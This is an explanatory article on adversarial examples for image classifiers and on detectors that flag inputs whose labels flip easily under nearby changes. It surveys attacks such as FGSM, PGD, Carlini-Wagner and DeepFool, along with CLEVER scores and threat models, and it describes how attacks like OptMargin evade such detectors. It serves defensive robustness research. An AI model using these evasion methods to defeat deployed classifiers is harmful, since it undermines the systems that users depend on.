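# Detecting Adversarial Inputs by Testing How Stable a Classifier's Label Is Nearby

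## Adversarial examples, local robustness and what each side knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) demonstrated the effect in deep neural networks. Some researchers have since tried to train classifiers that keep the right label under such changes. Others leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered inputs so the system can reject them.

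One family of detectors tests how stable the classifier's label is. The defender applies small changes (probes) to each incoming input, or to the classifier itself, and rejects the input if its label changes too easily. The defender sets the rejection threshold using benign inputs, which nobody has tampered with. This can work because an attacker who wants a small change will tend to stop just across the boundary between two labels, while a well-trained classifier should leave most ordinary inputs some way from that boundary. Whether this holds depends on how the attacker searched for the adversarial input and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

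### Classifiers, distances and test images

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual design. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the logits together are written Z(x). The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label f(x) is the class with the highest number. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score.

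Whether a change counts as small depends on the distance in use. Three are common:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker raises one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the change measures 2 in L0, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞. Carlini and Wagner use all three and regard none as a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people.

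Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception v3, a network common in attack papers, takes 268,203 numbers per image. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can ignore large changes in brightness. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in a later paper on detectors, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, caution against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

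The size of change that researchers allow differs accordingly. Common L∞ limits are 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021), whose detector counts the steps an attack needs to flip a label, converts these limits to L2. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a change of L2 length 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The L2 limit is looser, since it also admits images in which some pixels change by far more than 0.3.

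The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern that moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

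Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and summing the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 7. If the signs are random instead, the expected change is zero and the typical change is only about 0.02, because the contributions mostly cancel. Real networks are only roughly linear, but the arithmetic shows why random noise can leave a label unchanged when a chosen change of the same size would flip it. A defender who probes with random noise therefore measures something different from one who probes with an attack.

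Confidence is a poor guide to stability, as the panda suggests. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the exact relation for a linear classifier. The L2 distance from an input to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the two logits, divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A confidence of 99.3% implies a logit gap of about 5 or more. At the same confidence, a gap of 5 puts the boundary 1 away if the weight difference has length 5, but only 0.1 away if it has length 50.

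### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where the bars stand for whichever distance is in use. A related quantity is the boundary distance of x, the size of the smallest change that alters its label. Local robustness within ε means that no change of size ε or less reaches another label. An attack that flips the label with a change of size 0.5 shows that the boundary distance is at most 0.5. It cannot show that no smaller change would do. For that one needs a certificate, a proof that the label is constant within a stated distance, and proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks.

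Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, state the definition purely in terms of the classifier's own output, without reference to the correct label. They give an example of a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes a single number x and returns label 1 if 0.93199x − 0.64736 is zero or more, and label 0 otherwise, so its boundary is at about 0.6946. It correctly classifies all five training points, which are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1.

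With ε = 0.1, the classifier is locally robust at 0.4 and at 1, but not at 0.7, where a change of 0.0055 can flip the label even though the label is correct and nobody has tampered with the input. A wrong label can also be stable. If a new item whose true class is 1 measures 0.2, the classifier labels it 0, and that label survives any change smaller than 0.49.

In the same toy classifier, an attacker can evade a stability test by moving the input further past the boundary. Suppose the attacker starts from the point 1, whose boundary distance is 0.305, and wants label 0. Moving it to 0.69 takes a change of 0.31 and leaves it 0.005 past the boundary, where almost any probe will flip the label back. Moving it to 0.4 takes a change of 0.6, roughly double, but leaves it 0.295 past the boundary, almost as stable as the original. A detector that checks stability would catch the point at 0.69 and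 pass the one at 0.4. For images, it is an open question whether the attacker can make the longer move and still keep the change small.

Some authors also define global robustness, which requires the same property at every possible input. No useful classifier on a continuous range of inputs can have it, because points just on either side of a boundary get different labels. So some benign inputs may always be close enough to a boundary to look suspicious.

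### How the attacks search

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss J(x, y) grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y for the input x, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

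x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks tested mislabelled 89.4% of the images FGSM produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM takes a single step of full size ε without locating the decision boundary, so the resulting image may fall short of the boundary or land well beyond it.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) changes each pixel by 1 on a 0 to 255 scale at every step, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping pixels to within ε of their original values. For ε = 16 they used 20 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to search a fixed set of allowed changes for the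 one with the highest loss. PGD starts at a random point in the set and, if a step takes the image outside the set, brings it back in. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on sample MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the classifier as linear around the current image, take the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeat until the label changes. Because the search can end exactly on the boundary, they lengthen the total change by 2%. For a linear two-class classifier, the adversarial example therefore ends up one-fiftieth as far from the boundary as the original was. For a network the ratio is only approximate, but an example made this way is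 almost certain to have an unstable label.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a small change, usually towards a chosen target label t, and adds a control over how far past the boundary to go. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where the inner maximum runs over every class i other than t. The first term is the size of the change. The second falls as the target's logit pulls ahead of its strongest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. A binary search picks the constant c that balances the two. With κ = 0 the attack has no reason to go beyond a bare win for the target class. With κ = 10 it looks for a lead of 10 logits, which generally costs a larger change. The result is a high-confidence adversarial example, well inside the wrong class. For their main tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used κ = 0 for this attack and the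 2% overshoot for DeepFool. Both settings favour a detector that looks for unstable labels.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 attack, meaning that it is designed to change as few pixels as possible. JSMA uses gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the target class, changes the most influential pixels, and then recomputes the estimates. It reached its target 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input values on average, which would be about 32 pixels of an MNIST digit.

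Brendel, Rauber and Bethge showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker can find adversarial examples using only the classifier's final label, without access to gradients. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, which may look very different from the original. It proposes small random moves that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. The search follows the decision boundary towards the original, so it tends to finish very near the boundary. The attack needs many queries. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes later methods that reduce this number. One of them, Boundary Attack++, estimates the direction of the gradient from the labels of points near the boundary.

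A defender can run the same algorithms on an incoming image and count the steps until its label changes. This number is the attack cost. FGSM is not useful for this because it always takes one step.

### What the attacker and the defender know

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what each side knows and can do. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. The defender has benign examples and published attacks to use as probes, but knows nothing about how the attacker makes adversarial examples. They consider this realistic because datasets and attack code are public. One of their two detectors departs from this threat model by learning from adversarial examples as well as benign ones. The other sets its threshold using only benign examples.

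"White-box" usually means that the attacker has full access to the system under attack. Here the system has two parts, a classifier and a detector, and an attacker with full access to the classifier may or may not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge, or oblivious, adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is running. A perfect-knowledge, or adaptive, adversary also knows the detector and its parameters, and looks for an input that defeats both. A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but cannot inspect it. This adversary can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, hoping that the same inputs will also defeat the real detector.

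| Party | Knows the classifier? | Knows a detector is in use? | Knows the detector's parameters? | Knows how the attack works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious attacker | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limited-knowledge attacker | Yes | Yes | No, but can train a substitute | Yes |
| Adaptive attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defender in Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" only for an adaptive attacker. Zhao and colleagues use it for an attacker who may be oblivious, as is the case in their main experiments. In their discussion of threats to validity, they state their assumption that the adversary is unaware of the detection, and concede that a real one might find out, for instance through social engineering. They test adaptive attacks separately. A reader who sees "effective in the white-box setting" in this literature therefore has to check which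 kind of attacker the term refers to.

The oblivious attacker, who isn't trying to evade the detector, is the weakest of the three. Carlini and Wagner argue that any detector worth considering should pass this test easily. A detector that fails it will also miss examples from an attacker who is trying to evade it. Passing doesn't show that a detector works against stronger attackers, and all ten detectors in their 2017 paper failed against attackers who knew about them.

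### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs whose score passes a threshold. Its false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it rejects, and its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. Suppose a defender runs an attack on nine images, counts the steps needed to change each label, and treats fewer steps as more suspicious. The five benign images take 50, 40, 30, 20 and 8 steps, and the four adversarial examples take 25, 10, 4 and 2.

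If the defender rejects any image that takes fewer than 15 steps, they reject three of the four adversarial examples (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the five benign images (a false alarm rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 28 steps catches all four adversarial examples but also rejects two of the five benign images, a false alarm rate of 40%. Either rate means little without the other. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors built from a second neural network had to reject 40% of the benign images to detect 70% of the adversarial examples.

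AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting as half. The nine images make 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. The adversarial examples at 2 and 4 steps look more suspicious than all five benign images, the one at 10 more than four, and the one at 25 more than three. The total is 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a defender has to choose one to deploy a detector, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at the low false alarm rates that a working system needs.

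All three figures also depend on which inputs the experimenter counts. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial image" for everything their attacks produce, including images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a detection rate over such a set mixes successful attacks with failed ones. Clean images that the classifier mislabels are benign in the ordinary sense, because nobody has tampered with them, but Zhao and colleagues define a benign input as one that the classifier labels correctly. One of their two CIFAR-10 classifiers is right on only 80.3% of the test images, so the definition excludes about a fifth of them. A detector that rejects one of these mislabeled images raises a false alarm about tampering but also keeps the user from getting a wrong answer.

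## Measurements of label stability around benign and adversarial inputs

A stability test can only work if benign inputs keep their labels under changes that would flip an adversarial example's label. Zhao and colleagues expect this because training lowers the classifier's loss on each example gradually, over many passes, so a classifier that generalises well should give the same label to most points around a benign input. An attacker usually has other aims, such as making a small change, reaching a particular target label or using few queries, and ignores how stable the resulting label is.

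The part of this argument about training is doubtful. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked boundary distances during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran DeepFool on randomly chosen training and test images and averaged the size of the changes needed to alter the label. The average jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, without returning to its early peak. It fell even while the test error was still improving, which counts against overfitting as the cause. The same architectures kept a much larger average distance under adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels, so the networks were not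 too small to do better.

Ordinary training therefore brings the boundary closer to benign images, at least in the direction that DeepFool finds. Detection can still work, because benign inputs only need to be further from the boundary than adversarial examples, and DeepFool leaves its examples very close to it. But the gap then comes mainly from where attacks stop, which the attacker can change.

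### The CLEVER score

Measuring the gap requires an estimate of boundary distance, and a successful attack gives only an upper limit on that distance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that estimates a lower limit without running an attack.

Let c be the label the classifier gives to x, let j be a rival class, and let g(x) be the network's output for c minus its output for j. The label can change to j only if g falls to zero. Suppose that g never changes faster than L per unit of distance anywhere within a radius R of x. Then no change smaller than

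g(x) / L

can bring g to zero, provided that this ratio is at most R. If g(x) is 6 and L is 20, for example, the label is safe from class j out to a distance of 0.3. L is called a local Lipschitz constant, and for L2 changes it equals the greatest length that the gradient of g reaches within the radius. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, and the ratio becomes the exact distance formula from DeepFool.

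With the true value of L this would be a certificate. Finding the true value means searching a ball in hundreds or thousands of dimensions for its steepest point, which is infeasible for a large network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes CLEVER as a way to estimate L from a sample of gradients. The procedure of Weng and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within the radius, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the greatest length.
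2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has an upper endpoint, and the fitted endpoint is the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x) by the estimate, and cap the result at R, which they set to 5.

An untargeted score repeats the procedure for every rival class and takes the smallest result. Under extreme value theory, if the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because gradient lengths within the ball have an upper limit. In their tests, the fit was statistically acceptable for nearly all images.

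The result is still an estimate. If the sampling misses the steepest region and puts L at 15 instead of 20, the score in the example above rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and overstates the safe distance. Weng and colleagues checked how often this happened by comparing each score with the size of the change an attack needed. On two ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the L2 change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack for at most 4% of images. On Inception v3, it did for 15% to 25%, depending on the target class, though usually by a small amount.

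*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error can be much larger. If each pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before it enters an ordinary, fragile network, the output becomes flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Nearly every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, even though an attacker can change its labels about as easily as before. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow got around this by replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp that random sampling will almost never hit. Rounding errors inside a real network can unintentionally have a similar effect, and the CLEVER score does not show when this has happened.

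### Scores for benign and adversarial images

Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and for adversarial examples that four attacks made from them. These are the average untargeted scores, with the ratio of the benign score to each adversarial one:

| Input | MNIST score | Ratio | CIFAR-10 score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3.56 | – | 0.385 | – |
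| FGSM | 0.109 | 33 | 0.274 | 1.4 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 139 | 0.033 | 12 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 65 | 0.013 | 30 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.0004 | about 8,900 | 0.0005 | 770 |

The Carlini-Wagner examples are almost exactly on the boundary, as expected with κ = 0. At the other extreme, the 90% confidence intervals for FGSM on CIFAR-10 overlap heavily (0.385 ± 0.185 for benign images and 0.274 ± 0.163 for adversarial ones), so the difference could be due to chance. FGSM moved every pixel by 0.05, for a total L2 change of as much as 0.05 × √3072 = 2.8. In a separate experiment on the same images, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of only 0.41 on average, so an FGSM step can go far past the boundary.

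Zhao and colleagues also computed the score against individual rival classes. For Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST, it was 0.0004 against the second most likely class and 0.138 against the fifth most likely. The second most likely class is often the true label of the original image, so these examples are unstable mainly toward the class they started in. This fits the idea that the attack stopped just after crossing the decision boundary.

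Masking parts of an image gives similar results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a mask across CIFAR-10 images and recorded how much the classifier's confidence changed. It changed significantly more for adversarial examples, made with nine attacks, than for the originals. A detector based on this difference was more than 62% accurate in most cases and 96.5% accurate at best. If half the test images were adversarial, 62% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a detector can be weak even when the average difference is clear.

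One reason is that benign images vary so much. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes another robustness score, found that some images on an ordinary network scored as well as typical images on two much more robust networks. Mickisch and colleagues found that images the classifier gets wrong without any attack are on average significantly closer to the boundary than images it gets right, so they are more likely to cause false alarms.

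CLEVER is also far too slow to run on every incoming image. On a single GTX 1080 graphics card, Zhao and colleagues needed about 450 seconds to compute an untargeted score for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. A score against one chosen class took about a ninth as long, since each dataset has nine other classes. Because CLEVER was so slow, they counted the steps of an attack instead.

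### A flat boundary

A simple model shows how noise tests and attack counts relate to boundary distance, and how both can mislead. Suppose that the boundary near an input is a flat surface at distance d. A defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s. The label therefore flips with probability

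Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. An attack that moves a distance a straight towards the boundary at each step needs about d/a steps, rounded up.

Take s = 0.25 and a = 0.1, and compare a benign input with two adversarial examples, one just past the boundary and one pushed well beyond it:

| Input | d | Chance that one noise sample flips the label | Attack steps |
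|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 | about 1 in 32,000 | 10 |
| Just past the boundary | 0.01 | 48% | 1 |
| High-confidence | 1.5 | about 1 in a billion | 15 |

Both probes distinguish the example just past the boundary from the benign input. A defender who tries 100 noise samples will see about 48 flips for that example and almost certainly none for the benign input. The high-confidence adversarial example will almost certainly produce no flips either, so the noise test cannot separate it from the benign input. The attack separates the two but ranks them in the wrong order, since the adversarial example takes 15 steps and the benign input takes 10. If all the attacker's examples were like this one and all benign inputs had d = 1, a detector that treats fewer steps as more suspicious would have an AUROC of 0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

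Low stability indicates tampering only when attackers stop near the decision boundary. A high-confidence adversarial example can be more stable than a benign input, and then any threshold strict enough to reject the adversarial example also rejects the benign one. A defender can instead use a two-sided test, which rejects inputs whose label changes too easily under noise and inputs whose label is too hard to change with an attack.

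To achieve this reversal, the attacker has to make a larger change. If an input starts at distance d from a flat boundary, the attacker has to move it by more than 2d for it to end up more than d beyond the boundary. Here the change is 2.5 for the high-confidence example and 1.01 for the fragile one. But to get past a detector, the attacker only has to reach the threshold, which the defender will have set low enough to let most benign inputs through.

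### What higher confidence buys the attacker

Zhao and colleagues tested this trade-off by raising κ, the Carlini-Wagner attack's target margin between the wrong class's logit and the next highest. They then measured the number of steps an attack needed to flip the label again, the size of the original perturbation, and the adversarial input's CLEVER score.

| κ | Steps, MNIST | L2 change, MNIST | CLEVER, MNIST | L2 change, CIFAR-10 | CLEVER, CIFAR-10 |
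|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.71 | about 0 | 0.41 | about 0 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 1.91 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 20.28 | 2.11 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 31.29 | 2.32 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 42.59 | 2.53 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

On MNIST, when the attacker's change to the input was 48% larger, flipping the label took about 42 times as many steps. The attacker needed relatively little extra change to achieve this increase because an example that starts on the decision boundary has almost no stability.

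However, adversarial examples at κ = 8 still had lower CLEVER scores than benign images, at 0.17 against 3.56 on MNIST and 0.13 against 0.385 on CIFAR-10. Under the flat model, they would be further from the boundary than these scores suggest. On MNIST, the model places them 2.53 − 1.71 = 0.82 past the boundary, about half as far as the originals were on the other side. On CIFAR-10, it places them 0.58 past, which is further than the 0.41 the originals started from. Either the boundary curves around these examples, other boundaries lie closer, or the score underestimates their distance from the boundary.

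The benign MNIST score of 3.56 is hard to take literally. It is an estimated lower limit on how far an input must move before its label changes. If it measures L2 distance on the same network, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average change of 1.71 was less than half that limit. The scores are probably safer to use for ranking inputs than as distances.

Even with these doubts, the attacker has room to go further. The flat model puts the point of reversal at twice the initial change, which is an L2 distance of about 3.4 on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The usual per-pixel limits convert to larger L2 limits, 8.4 on MNIST and about 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

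The estimated distance grew proportionally less than the lead in logits. When κ quadrupled from 2 to 8, the MNIST CLEVER score rose by only about half. If the actual leads were close to κ, the estimated slope must have risen from about 18 to 47 logits per unit of distance. The attack found inputs where the classifier was more confident but its output also changed more steeply.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point while its output changes arbitrarily steeply nearby, so no level of confidence rules out such steepness. Their proof uses a classifier with two classes. The logit of class 2 is always 0. The logit of class 1 is A at the chosen point and falls by n for every unit moved in one particular direction.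 A sets the confidence, and n, which can be chosen independently of A, sets the slope.

A steep slope alone does not make a label unstable, because the distance to the boundary is A/n, as in any linear classifier. When n is 1,000, that distance is 0.01 if A is 10 and 10 if A is 10,000. The theorem shows that such points can exist, but not how common they are in trained networks. Asante and colleagues measured how far the logits moved, per unit of input change, when they cropped, flipped or partly erased CIFAR-10 training images. Midway through one training run, this ratio was 0.22 for the median image, above 0.66 for the top 1%, and 2.8 for the highest image.

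### Random directions and the worst direction

Noise can be much larger than the distance to the decision boundary and still rarely change the label. In the flat model, noise with s = 0.25 on the 784 values of an MNIST image has a typical length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. If the boundary is 1 away, this noise flips the label only about once in 32,000 tries, because almost all of its length is parallel to the boundary.

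Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same relation in reverse. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, and its boundary is flat, then the nearest error is at distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives d = 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies are. In three dimensions the typical copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error itself. The contrast between random and chosen changes comes from the number of dimensions.

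Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the flat model. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line that the flat model predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the error rates in noise, and that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

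The agreement is looser for single images. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat model predicts that the poodle boundary is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph produced a different error, "indri", at 0.024. The rate of one kind of error in noise is therefore little help in estimating how close another class may be.

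They also tested two ways of making classifiers more robust. Training on noisy images mostly raised the amount of noise a classifier could tolerate, while adversarial training mostly raised the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, each method raised both quantities, but the adversarially trained classifier departed furthest from the flat model because its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would suggest. On MNIST, adversarial training improved resistance to small adversarial changes but did not improve performance in noise. A noise test and an attack can therefore give different results for the same input, depending on how the defender trained the classifier.

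The boundary is close in more than one or two directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the closest boundary around each. They then searched again at right angles to every direction already found, up to 50 times. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was usually only slightly further away in random mixtures of these directions.

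This is compatible with resistance to noise, because random noise has only about √(50/3072), or 13%, of its length within these 50 of the 3,072 directions. But a defender who probes with an attack will quickly find one of the close directions, whether the image is benign or adversarial.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the image and made it flatter, and that the training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy. The flatness seems at odds with the finding that adversarially trained classifiers fit the flat model worst. One possible explanation is that these classifiers have several flat boundaries around an image, since Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes nearby. Errors in noise would then add up across the boundaries, and the formula for a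 single boundary would underestimate the distance to the nearest one.

### Boundaries around adversarial examples

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from benign and adversarial inputs to the decision boundary in random directions, and recorded the class on the other side. From each CIFAR-10 image, they moved along 1,000 random orthogonal directions until the label changed. For MNIST, they used 784 directions, both forwards and backwards.

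Around Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0, the boundary was very close in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the original one. Region classification, a defence by Cao and Gong, can exploit this because it labels 100 random points in a small cube around the input and returns the most common label. In tests on 100 images per dataset, it recovered the correct label for 95% of these examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

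He and colleagues then designed an attack, OptMargin, to produce adversarial examples with more stable labels. It works like the Carlini-Wagner attack but has to fool 20 copies of the classifier at once. One copy is given the image itself, and each of the other 19 is given the image shifted by a fixed amount in a different random direction. An image that fools all 20 tends to keep its wrong label under other random shifts. Region classification recovered the correct label for only 1% of the OptMargin examples on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

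On MNIST, this extra stability required a change about 2.2 times as large as the one made by the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0. The alterations were visible but left the digit readable. On CIFAR-10, the change was only 37% larger than with κ = 0. Setting κ to 40 required larger changes, 2.9 times the κ = 0 size on MNIST and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore achieve stability with a smaller change by seeking it directly than by raising the confidence.

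Overall, OptMargin and FGSM examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were still less stable under random changes than benign images, though the difference had shrunk. On MNIST, benign images and OptMargin examples overlapped so much that no single threshold on the smallest or median boundary distance could separate them without many false positives or many false negatives. Adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10, where it moved the boundary further from benign images, but on MNIST it brought the boundary closer in random directions.

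He and colleagues got better results by training a small neural network on the full list of distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. With OptMargin examples in its training data, this detector missed 7.2% of new OptMargin examples on MNIST and raised false alarms on 9.6% of benign images. When the only adversarial examples in its training data were κ = 0 examples, it missed 1.0% of new κ = 0 examples but 74.1% of the OptMargin ones. Even a detector trained on FGSM examples did poorly on them. On a small ImageNet sample, it rejected 39% of the benign images and missed 41% of the adversarial ones.

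## Detectors that apply random changes, tested on fixed attacks

To use differences in stability for detection, a defender needs a score that is cheap enough to compute for every input. Many detectors get one by making random changes and recording how the classifier's output moves. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the incoming input and record the output.
2. Make n changed versions of the input, or of the classifier, and record the n new outputs.
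3. Reduce the differences to one score, such as the share of the n labels that differ from the original label.
4. Reject the input if the score is above a threshold, for example the value that only 5% of benign inputs exceed.

The score is an estimate, because it depends on which random changes the defender draws. If 5% of all possible changes would flip an input's label, a sample of 100 will show about 5 flips, give or take 2. A sample of 10,000 makes the error in the estimated share ten times smaller but takes a hundred times as much computation.

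Researchers usually test these detectors on fixed attacks. They make adversarial examples by attacking the classifier alone, as an oblivious attacker would, and then run the detector on the results.

### Voting over a neighbourhood

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) introduced region-based classification, the majority vote over nearby points that He and colleagues defeated with OptMargin. In their tests, Cao and Gong drew 1,000 random points from the cube around each image, in which every pixel can differ from the original by up to r.

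Cao and Gong chose r using only benign images. They started at 0 and raised r in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote was at least as accurate as the plain classifier on 5,000 validation images. This gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and r = 0.02 on CIFAR-10. On test images, the vote and the plain classifier had the same accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

A random point in such a cube is typically r√(n/3) away from the image, where n is the number of pixel values, or about 4.8 on MNIST and 0.64 on CIFAR-10. The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the same images by 2.0 and 0.19 on average, so the random changes are two to three times as large as the attack's.

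The vote nevertheless tends to return the original label. Cao and Gong took one image of a 0, made adversarial examples for each of the nine other digits, and drew 10,000 points around each example. For most of the examples, the majority of points got the label 0. The wrong class must therefore fill less than half of the cube around these examples, which means that the boundary bends around them or that several boundaries meet near them. If the boundary were flat, an example just past it would have slightly more than half of its cube on the wrong side, and the vote would confirm the wrong label.

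Cao and Gong designed the method to correct labels, not to detect adversarial inputs. They object to detectors because someone has to decide what to do with each rejected input, which is impractical in a self-driving car. But a defender could turn the vote into a detector, without needing any adversarial examples, by rejecting any image whose majority label differs from the classifier's original label.

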